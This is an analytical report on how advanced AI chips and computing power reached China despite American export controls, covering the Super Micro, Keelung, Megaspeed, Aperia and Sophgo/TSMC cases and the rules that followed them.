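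Trade records are good circumstantial evidence that OBON is Company-1. Its imports under the code for AI servers fell steeply around the time of the October 2024 pause, climbed steeply in April and May 2025, and had slowed again before the August audit. These records cover goods entering Thailand, so they can show that a buyer is unusual but not that it sent the goods on.

The surge in spring 2025 came just before the United States was due to require permits for AI chip sales to Thailand, under a rule that the Trump administration scrapped before it took effect. Both smugglers and honest Thai customers had an obvious reason to buy before the deadline, so the size of the orders compared with the customer's known business was a better clue than their timing. In May 2024 OBON had announced a small data centre in Bangkok to launch Siam AI, a separate cloud company that later became Thailand's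 first official Nvidia cloud partner. Siam AI's chief executive says the company was not involved in any smuggling.

If Company-1 was a locally owned Thai company, the November 2026 rule would now require a licence for such a sale. The government could then question the stated end user before the servers left. In 2024 and 2025, Super Micro was mainly responsible for that check.

### A guilty plea and a trial in 2027

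Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts, which AsiaOne lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The plea makes the existence of a scheme much harder to dispute, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew.

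Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The lawyer argued that the subpoenaed documents might help Liaw's defence.

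Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, but Constantin wrote in October that Chang had not appeared in court. Constantin's report fits the prosecutors' account better.

Super Micro is not a defendant. It says that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, has told investors that the company was a victim. The company has cut ties with all three men. In August 2026, Supermicro (2026) announced that an investigation led by independent directors had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. The company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct.

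Both findings could be correct even if prosecutors prove everything they allege. Liaw had left by then, so he was not a "current" manager. The investigation also did not find that Super Micro had "directly" sold controlled products to "known" restricted parties, but a sale through Company-1 would have been indirect, with the real customer hidden. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, summarized the announcement as "nothing to see here".

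The authorities are still investigating. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* that the grand jury subpoena also concerns Super Micro's compliance programme and internal controls, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission and BIS have made inquiries. Officials in Singapore have described Super Micro's cooperation as "limited", which the company disputes, according to Gerut (2026) in *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend, says Megaspeed was 'never' its customer*.

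BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, and Liaw was a director as well as an employee. If the charges against him are true, his deception of the compliance team may not fully protect Super Micro from a civil penalty. The company could reasonably reply that he was working against its controls rather than carrying out its policy. Prosecutors have so far charged only individuals.

### The Keelung charges

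In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, filed charges on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The defendants include an Nvidia manager and two former Super Micro employees. The headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the number of defendants as eight, while AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) and Stan's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (2026) give nine. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

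Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. If each server held eight chips, the 74 contained 592 B300s, each more than twice as fast as an H100 in 8-bit operations. So even this much smaller case exceeded the computing power threshold in BIS's rule on remote access.

Some of the defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan that helped with the eight servers sent there, and some allegedly created fake websites and false customer information. According to the prosecutors' document, a purchase of more than eight high-end servers requires the seller's staff to visit the customer, so an order for exactly eight would avoid a visit. AP does not report that the group chose the number for this reason, and it may be a coincidence, but Iran's brokers asked for small lots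 of gauges to avoid attention.

The Nvidia manager's alleged role is the most worrying part of the case. Prosecutors call him the "key figure" because he was responsible for authorising the chips' release, and they are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others. Nvidia's review of Zheng's order worked because it was independent of the people who wanted the sale. If the Keelung charges are true, some buyers had help at both the server maker and Nvidia.

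Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation. If so, the company deserves some credit, though by then it was also under investigation in the United States.

### When the seller does not want to know

Know-your-customer checks depend on the seller wanting to know who the customer is. In a large company, the compliance team may want to know while some of the salespeople do not. Super Micro's compliance team singled out Company-1 for scrutiny three times in less than a year, but it could not keep a hold in place. Liaw, a founder and director, worked in business development, where a customer spending billions of dollars was very welcome. Jay Clayton, the US Attorney in Manhattan, said the aim of the alleged scheme was to drive sales and generate revenue.

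Hsu's purchases from Lenovo showed that smuggling chips does not require an insider. But prosecutors allege that people on the seller's side helped in Tampa, at Super Micro and in Keelung. MKS sales staff in Shanghai played a similar part in supplying Iran. With so few cases, it is hard to say how common this is. An insider can find out what worries the compliance team and prepare a document that addresses it, such as a lease, while an outsider like Hsu has to invent a customer and keep the story believable as new questions come up.

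Some of this is fairly easy to fix. A company can stop sales staff from lifting holds or choosing the auditors, and it can pay bonuses only after a customer has shown that the servers are running. These measures would help less against a founder whom junior staff are reluctant to contradict, and they would not help at all if the compliance team were corrupt. An outside check by the chipmaker or a government is therefore useful even when the seller's procedures seem sound.

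Nvidia has become stricter since these cases. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) described more demanding checks on servers in July 2026. In November, Nvidia told Dell, Super Micro and other partners to suspend deliveries of AI servers to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries, according to *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (Thailand Business News, 2026). A regional halt makes it harder for insiders to vouch for a false customer, because the seller no longer judges customers one by one. It also cuts off honest buyers in those countries, who cannot earn an exception by proving that they run their own servers.

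## Cloud companies as buyers, and computing rented from abroad

A cloud company has an ordinary reason to buy thousands of AI servers, which makes it useful to a hidden buyer in two ways. It can order servers, claim that it will rent them out, and send them to China instead. This is diversion, and in the invented order Harbour Data did it by flying its servers on to the institute. Or the company can keep the servers in its own data hall and rent them over the internet to a customer in China. No chip then leaves the declared address, and until November 2026 this was usually legal, even if the chip seller knew little or nothing about the customer.

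Chip diversion and the rental of computing from abroad call for different evidence, though news reports often conflate them, partly because one company can do both. An inspector can detect diversion by counting the chips in a data centre, but the count won't reveal who is using the machines. A customer list can reveal a Chinese tenant, but renting to one doesn't mean that any chips are missing.

### Megaspeed's origins

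American investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, diverted chips to China. The company is also known to rent computing power to a Chinese customer, and this rental is easy to confuse with the suspected diversion.

Megaspeed began as part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to Huang Le Ltd., a company in the British Virgin Islands. According to Thairath Online, a Thai news site, the split came five months after the United States imposed its chip controls. Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Alice Huang, controlled Huang Le Ltd. and was Megaspeed's chief executive until 2025.

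Accounts differ on how close Megaspeed is to the Chinese state. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes 7Road's investors as state-backed. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that the Chinese government helped finance the Singapore entity. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, Nvidia says that Megaspeed's owners and operations are all outside China and that it has no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia could be right about the shareholders even if 7Road's investors are state-backed, because 7Road has sold Megaspeed. But a holding company in the British Virgin Islands makes Megaspeed's ownership hard for outsiders to check.

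Megaspeed quickly bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through Aivres Systems, the Californian subsidiary of Inspur. Inspur is a Chinese technology company that the United States has sanctioned for helping the Chinese military. The sanctions did not automatically cover Aivres, so it could remain a supplier. By November 2025, customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia showed that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwell chips.

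### The missing 50,000

Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a chip-smuggling study by an American research group, estimates that the missing 50,000 chips have the computing power of roughly 111,000 H100s and are worth about $1.7 billion. They account for almost 40 percent of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions, although the low end of its estimate of how much Megaspeed actually diverted is zero.

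This caution seems right, because the gap could have ordinary causes. The import figures run to November 2025, and chips that arrived after Nvidia's staff visited a site would be missing from the catalogue. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia might appear in both countries' customs records. Megaspeed might also have stored some equipment, returned some to suppliers or sold some lawfully to another operator in the region. But the gap is 37 percent of the imports, a lot for any one of these causes to explain.

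The location of the GPUs can be checked physically. At eight chips per server, 50,000 GPUs would fill 6,250 servers and draw about 60 megawatts. If they are running in Southeast Asia, someone is supplying them with a building and a large power connection, and Megaspeed could show inspectors where they are.

Megaspeed says it does lawful business and complies with American export controls. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The census will be much more convincing if the firm publishes serial numbers and locations and lets outsiders switch on machines they choose. Simply counting boxes would prove little, because Company-1 allegedly showed auditors replica servers. Megaspeed and Company-1 appear to be different companies, since Epoch notes that they seem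 to have had different suppliers.

### Two years of investigation

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. This chronology comes from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

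When Bloomberg reported the gap in December 2025, Nvidia said that it had found no evidence of diversion. By then it had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for about six months. The two positions are compatible, since a seller can cut off a customer as a precaution, but the public comment alone would have left people too reassured.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to think well of Megaspeed, which had bought billions of dollars' worth of its products. This is not evidence that chips went to China, but it is a good reason to want someone other than Nvidia to check.

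Accounts also differ on how hard the American government pursued the case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department stopped its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. A week later the two departments issued their joint statement, partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. They confirmed the criminal investigation but did not mention the lawyer. Both accounts could be partly true, since the Commerce Department might have paused its own work and still handed the case to prosecutors.

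On 23 November 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule, points out that BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that diversion had happened. The listing covers everything subject to American export rules, and BIS will refuse licence applications by default. BIS had good reason to name each related company because its rule on affiliates remains suspended.

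One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to a CNBC report that Bot Mutiny cites. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal avenues to protect its reputation.

The listing cuts Megaspeed off from American technology on far less evidence than a criminal conviction would need. Bot Mutiny found no report of charges against the company as of 24 November. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the same day that Singaporean authorities had investigated Alice Huang and released her because they had no basis for prosecution. They are still examining whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025.

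### The Aperia case

Singapore has brought charges against other buyers of AI servers. The case began with an anonymous tip about servers going from Singapore to Malaysia. Investigators found that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which exported them. In March 2025 the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said he was not certain whether Malaysia was the final destination, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

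Prosecutors may not need to find out, because they have charged the defendants with lying to the sellers. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), three executives of the Aperia Group allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. The executives are Alan Wei, the chief executive, Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer, and Aaron Woon, the head of sales. One of the accused companies is Aperia Cloud Services (II).

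Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly made a similar claim using a less plausible company. Police say that in November 2023 he falsely told Super Micro that he worked for a firm called Luxuriate Your Life, and that it would keep the servers and lease them to other companies. A false buyer who claims to lease servers doesn't have to explain what they will be used for, as a manufacturer buying 700 of them would, because he can say that his customers will decide. To check this, a seller could ask for signed contracts with those customers, or for proof of a hall with enough power.

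Epoch estimates that the case against Aperia involves about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, and the one against Li about 5,600 worth $140 million.

In the latest charges, on 13 November 2026, prosecutors accused a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, of 41 offences. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that he was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, and that these companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes the offences more precisely as consenting to money laundering by the two companies. According to the police's theory, Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, so a company that bought them with reasonable grounds to suspect this was handling the proceeds of crime.

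If each server held eight chips, the 917 servers contained about 7,300 chips, nearly three-quarters of Epoch's figure for Aperia. A company that really was the end user would have had no reason to sell so many. The alleged sales also put at least one more company between the American manufacturers and whoever ended up using the servers.

Prosecutors have charged five people and six companies. The first four people charged had not entered pleas by July 2026 (*Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*, 2026). That month, the charges against Wei rose to 11, and prosecutors accused him of spending more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds on a house (Alkhatib, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Police have barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million.

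Fraud law suits a country like Singapore, which enforces its own laws rather than America's. It treats the manufacturer as the victim, and prosecutors can rely on emails and order forms without tracing any chips to China. But it works only if the buyer made a false statement, so prosecutors have a very weak case if the manufacturer never asked about the end user.

Sales figures are a poor guide to where chips end up, so Nvidia's large sales in Singapore are weak evidence of smuggling through the country. A Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. The rest of what Nvidia billed to companies there was for goods that went elsewhere.

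### Renting chips that stay abroad

Suppose Harbour had kept its 64 servers and rented them to the institute. The institute's engineers would have sent their code and training data over the internet, trained a model on Harbour's machines and downloaded it. They would have had the same model as if they had owned the servers. American export law mainly controls the movement of goods, software and technical information, and the chips would not have moved.

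Large Chinese companies have openly rented computing power this way. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract in December 2025 to remotely use 15,000 B200 chips supplied by a Japanese cloud company. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where many Chinese customers reserve capacity for five to seven years. Carnegie found nothing clandestine or illegal in such contracts under the law as of May 2026.

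Other chains involve more companies. Aivres sold Nvidia chips to Megaspeed, which leased capacity at many of its Southeast Asian sites to Alibaba. Megaspeed was a tenant of Bridge Data Centres, which the investment firm Bain Capital owns, until Bridge removed it. A landlord like Bridge can measure how much electricity its tenant uses but may never learn who the tenant's customers are. Similarly, Aivres could know what Megaspeed ordered without knowing who would use the chips. Alibaba has said that it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its own data centres, but this does not rule out renting them in another company's.

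Customers can still have reason to hide that they are renting computing power. Renting was generally lawful before November 2026, but sanctions and restrictions on some end uses still applied, as Epoch notes. Carnegie counts at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. A military institute would probably have found it harder than Tencent to sign a contract in its own name.

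### Chinese-owned companies in the United States

A Chinese company can also buy chips in the United States through a business it owns there. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation in November 2026 found advanced Nvidia chips at American companies with Chinese owners. Some of these companies had leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

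"Leased or sold" covers different acts. Buying the chips is a domestic transaction and usually needs no export licence, even if the buyer's parent is in China. If the company keeps the chips in California and leases time on them, only data leaves the country. If it ships them to Malaysia, it becomes an exporter. Until 19 November 2026, it could usually have done that without a licence if the customer was a genuine Malaysian firm. The CBS findings therefore show a route that Chinese companies could use, and perhaps a gap in the law, but they do not establish that anyone broke the law.

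Janford and Hao Global allegedly posed as American buyers for customers in China, but a Chinese-owned American company can buy chips without hiding its owner. The government has no export filing to examine until the chips leave the country, and may never get one if they stay.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider usually knows much more about its customer than a chip manufacturer knows about the final user of a server. The relationship lasts as long as the rental, and the provider's own machines record it. When a reseller rents capacity in bulk and rents it out again, the provider loses much of this information about the final user.

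| Record | Direct rental | Rental through a reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The customer's name, contacts and login addresses | The reseller's name, and sometimes the addresses of its users |
| Payment | The customer's bank or card | The reseller's bank |
| Scale | How many chips one customer reserves and for how long | The total for all the reseller's customers |
| Timing | When the customer's jobs run and how heavily they load the chips | The same activity, but often with no way to link it to one customer |

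The timing of a customer's chip use can hint at what the customer is doing, but it doesn't identify the model. Training a large model tends to keep a whole block of chips busy for weeks, while a chatbot's load often rises and falls with its users' day. Providers also commonly promise not to look at customers' data, and businesses would be reluctant to rent from a provider that looked.

A reseller hides a small customer better than a large one. If 50 firms share its capacity, the provider can't easily tell their jobs apart, but it can still see a single job that uses 2,000 chips for two months and ask the reseller who is running it. A large customer could split the work among several resellers, but training one large model works best on chips with very fast connections between them, so spreading the job over unconnected sites would slow it down.

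Payments can also expose the arrangement. A reseller with one hidden customer may receive a payment and pass on nearly the same amount, as Hao Global did, and repeat this every month until the rental ends.

### Between 670,000 and 9 million

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese firms rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents, though the low and high figures measure different things.

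To reach the upper figure, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Removing the chips that serve America's leading AI developers leaves about 11 million, and further adjustments bring the total to 9 million. Anyone could rent this capacity, including banks, universities and every AI start-up outside China, so Chinese firms could have used all of it only if no one else had rented any.

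The lower figure is based on rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. A simulation by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives about 1 million. That seems a more reasonable guess than 670,000, since reporters are unlikely to have found every large contract. Tencent's deal alone covers more than 30,000 H100-equivalents, and a few unreported deals of that size would raise the total noticeably.

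The range is so wide because cloud providers have not published the figures. They know where they send their bills, but King is not aware of any provider that shares a total with the public or the American government. Even a provider that wanted to share its total might count a reseller in Singapore as a Singaporean customer.

The importance of the rentals depends on how much computing power China already has. King calculates that even the lower figure, 670,000 H100-equivalents, could increase China's computing power by more than 60 percent. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and 670,000 is only 24 percent of that. The lower rental figure is close to Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If both are roughly right, Chinese firms have gained about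 as much computing power from renting, most of it apparently legal, as from smuggling.

### The law since November 2026

Under the BIS rule on remote access, sellers now need a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres with large Chinese customers. Tencent's 15,000 chips are more than 40 times the rule's threshold. Morrison Foerster says the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" such companies and counts Hong Kong as part of China. The word "for" matters when a reseller signs the contract, because a Chinese company may still be using the chips.

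The licence applies to the movement of chips, though, not to the rental contract. A data centre equipped before November 2026 does not need to import anything to keep serving a Chinese customer. It would need new chips to expand or to keep up with newer models, and its suppliers would then have to ask who its customers are. The rule may therefore take years to fully affect customers with long contracts. BIS's summary also refers only to overseas data centres, so this part of the rule does not seem to cover a Chinese firm that rents chips inside the United States.

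BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that shoppers and social media users see. It reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which is harder to verify than where the customer is headquartered. A company that rents 10,000 chips for recommendations could use some of them to train a language model without any change to its invoices.

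The rule took effect immediately but could still change, because BIS issued it as an interim final rule and is accepting public comments until 18 January 2027. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which gives governments such as Malaysia's their own reason to inspect data centres.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large AI models. More than two years later, King's series on cloud computing still treats know-your-customer frameworks as ideas to explore. The ownership check in the November 2026 rule is narrower. It serves only the chip controls, so a provider could carry it out perfectly and still have no reason to ask an American customer what it was training.

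## Sophgo, TSMC and the chips made for Huawei

Megaspeed and Aperia bought finished servers. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, designs its own AI processors, called Ascend, and needed a factory to make them. In 2020, the United States cut it off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. But TSMC continued to make dies (bare chips, before packaging) that ended up in Ascend processors. Another Chinese company, Sophgo, had placed the orders that matched those dies. Some members of Congress call Sophgo a Huawei front company, but Sophgo denies any business with Huawei.

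### What a foundry knows about a chip

Most companies that design advanced chips send the circuit layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry prints many copies of the layout on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and each copy is a die. The dies then need packaging, which means mounting one or more of them on a base, often next to memory chips, and sealing them into a finished processor. The foundry may do this itself, or the customer may send the wafers to another firm.

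A foundry can be fooled even though it has the full layout of every chip it makes. In a rule issued after the Sophgo case, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance can be difficult to judge from the file anyway. If another firm does the packaging, the foundry may also not know how many dies will go into each processor.

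Since October 2022, a foundry that uses American technology has needed a licence to send any customer in China a chip above a certain performance threshold. A proxy for Huawei therefore had to hide both the real buyer and the chip's performance. Khan's network told SCOPE that its centrifuge casings were for the oil industry. A chip designer can tell a simpler lie by understating its chip's performance.

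BIS had warned foundries to watch for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI processors use. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold. A customer could order a die just under the limit and have another firm package it into a more powerful product.

### The die in the Ascend 910B

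The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. When Huawei later released the Ascend 910B, some reports said that SMIC, mainland China's largest foundry, had made it.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a research firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC die in a 910B. A source told Reuters that TSMC notified the American government after learning of the finding. TSMC also stopped shipments to Sophgo, which had ordered chips that matched the die. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024) covered the halt on 28 October.

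Sophgo was not on an American restricted list at the time, as Clarke notes in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. It is a sister company of Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines that Taiwanese investigators have suspected of hiring engineers through disguised companies. Sophgo said on its website that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List, along with 15 other companies in China and Singapore.

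Reuters could not determine how the die had reached Huawei. Sophgo's denial is hard to believe, although the public evidence does not show who at the company knew what. A buyer could in principle have resold Sophgo's chips without its knowledge, but that would not explain why a chip Sophgo ordered as its own matched the one in Huawei's processor. A designer that sells chips in very large numbers would also normally know what its customers were building with them.

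If Sophgo was a front, it is the only known intermediary between Huawei and TSMC, whereas Iran used five to buy its gauges. Huawei may have needed fewer because Sophgo was a real chip designer and so had an ordinary reason to order from a foundry.

### How many processors the dies could supply

Senator Elizabeth Warren writes in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Huawei used an intermediary to order "potentially millions" of advanced chips. In 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, reported that government officials had told him of more than two million dies. The policy analyst Lennart Heim put the number at almost three million the same year. Neither estimate comes from TSMC, which must know the exact figure from its own records.

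A 910B contains one of these dies, and its successor, the 910C, contains two. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that Huawei was expected to produce 653,000 910Cs with TSMC dies, which would take about 1.3 million dies. A 910C is roughly three-quarters as fast as an H100.

| Dies | Basis | 910Cs they could supply | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | Expected production reported by Notebookcheck | 653,000 | About 490,000 |
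| 2 million | Officials who spoke to Allen | 1 million | About 750,000 |
| 3 million | Heim's estimate, rounded up | 1.5 million | About 1.1 million |

The real totals would be lower, because packaging ruins some dies and Huawei used others in 910Bs. Even so, the Sophgo orders may have given China about as much computing power as all the finished AI chips smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. Epoch's central estimate for those smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

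### What a teardown can prove

Foundries build transistors in slightly different ways, and the differences are visible under an electron microscope. A laboratory can tell whether TSMC or SMIC made a die, without seeing an invoice, by comparing the shapes and sizes of its features with those of chips whose maker is known. Covering the brand name with a label, as the smugglers in New Jersey did with Nvidia's, doesn't change these features.

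To identify Sophgo, someone had to compare the die from the teardown with TSMC's orders. Sophgo's paperwork could have looked normal until TechInsights gave TSMC a reason to check it against a Huawei product.

TSMC might have been able to make a similar comparison much earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, the chip Sophgo ordered closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the cut-off. If so, TSMC already had a layout on file that could have raised suspicion. Its contracts may have limited such comparisons, but a foundry could ask customers for permission to screen new designs against those of companies it can no longer supply.

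Teardowns also come late, because an analyst needs a finished processor, and the foundry may have delivered many dies by the time one is on sale. TechInsights was able to take apart a 910B because Huawei supplies its processors to other companies. A buyer that kept every chip in its own data centre would be much harder to catch this way.

Stopping the orders also did not recover the dies already delivered. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. According to a December letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), the firm found that TSMC and the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix had made critical components of the processor. TSMC replied that the die was the same one that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production and sales had stopped since then. Both statements can be true if Huawei had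 stockpiled the dies.

### A possible $1 billion fine

It is unclear whether TSMC has paid a penalty. Warren's letter of July 2026 cites an April 2025 press report that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more, but does not mention one being imposed. Notebookcheck writes that TSMC "got fined" $1 billion, but it may have mistaken the possible fine for an actual one. In its letter, the House committee praises the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, which suggests that officials had taken some action by December 2025.

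The maximum civil penalty is usually twice the value of the transaction, so a $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million worth of chips, or roughly $170 to $250 per die for two to three million dies. By comparison, Hsu paid Lenovo about $23,000 for each Nvidia GPU. The comparison is loose because a die still needs memory and packaging, but it shows how little money a buyer may have to move through a front when ordering only the manufacturing.

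A large fine would give foundries a reason to study suspicious designs instead of relying on what customers tell them, even if no one can prove that TSMC knew about Huawei. But TSMC reported the problem itself, and punishing it heavily could discourage other companies from coming forward. The size of the fine should probably depend on what TSMC could have learned from its own files. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that export penalties are rising, while government training and outreach for companies have slowed.

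### The foundry rule

In January 2025 BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the rule requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that any logic chip made with a "16/14 nanometer" process or a more advanced one is a controlled AI chip. They need a licence to export such a chip anywhere in the world unless they can overcome the presumption.

BIS chose the manufacturing process as the starting point because a foundry such as TSMC knows which process it is using, while a customer can lie about what its chip is for.

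One way for a foundry to overcome the presumption is to make the chip for a designer that BIS trusts. BIS approved 33 designers at the outset, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, but none from mainland China. It also created a temporary category of "authorized" designers for companies that are based in Taiwan or certain other places and have no parent in China. The foundry must complete a KYC form for these designers and report to BIS every quarter on the chips it sells them. The form covers familiar red flags and whether anybody seems to be overpaying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for full approval.

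The other way is to count transistors. *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives a limit of 30 billion, with further tests that depend on memory. The count covers the finished package, so a customer cannot pass by ordering two dies that are each under the limit and joining them later. Either the foundry or one of the 24 packaging firms that BIS initially approved has to confirm the count. In a case like Sophgo's, the foundry therefore no longer has to accept the customer's word about the final product.

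### A gap for companies outside China

The rule created a presumption about how a chip was classified, but the requirement for a licence to export such chips worldwide came from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. Months later, in May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry still needed a licence to send a controlled chip to China, but it was unclear whether it needed one to send the chip to an unknown designer in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia.

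Warren argues that this brought back the conditions that had let Huawei obtain its dies. In a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, says more cautiously that the announcement "created ambiguity". His description seems fairer, because the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate American controls. But Kessler's answer doesn't help much when the foundry doesn't know that its customer is a front, which is the problem the foundry rule was meant to deal with.

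BIS closed a related gap on 31 May 2026 with guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Former State Department official Chris McGuire pointed out that front companies might still order custom chips from a foundry (Nellis 2026, *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*). In June, two senators, one from each party, asked BIS to address this. In August, Moolenaar (2026) asked whether BIS had found any diversion caused by companies not following the foundry rule.

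### TSMC's checks since November 2026

The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 also tightened the foundry controls. Morrison Foerster says it narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based. According to 이's Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026), BIS sharply cut back the route through approved packaging firms to stop Chinese companies from using paper companies in third countries.

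TSMC responded by halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains an American licence, two people told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC could previously check a Chinese customer's design and conclude that the chip was too weak to need a licence. Some Chinese AI chip designers could still use its 7-nanometre process until the new rule took effect, two years after the discovery in the 910B. Affected customers can now generally use only the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

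This measure is blunt, since it stops even Chinese designers whose chips really are below the performance threshold. But it is far harder to evade with a false specification, because TSMC no longer has to decide whether a Chinese customer is telling the truth about its chip.

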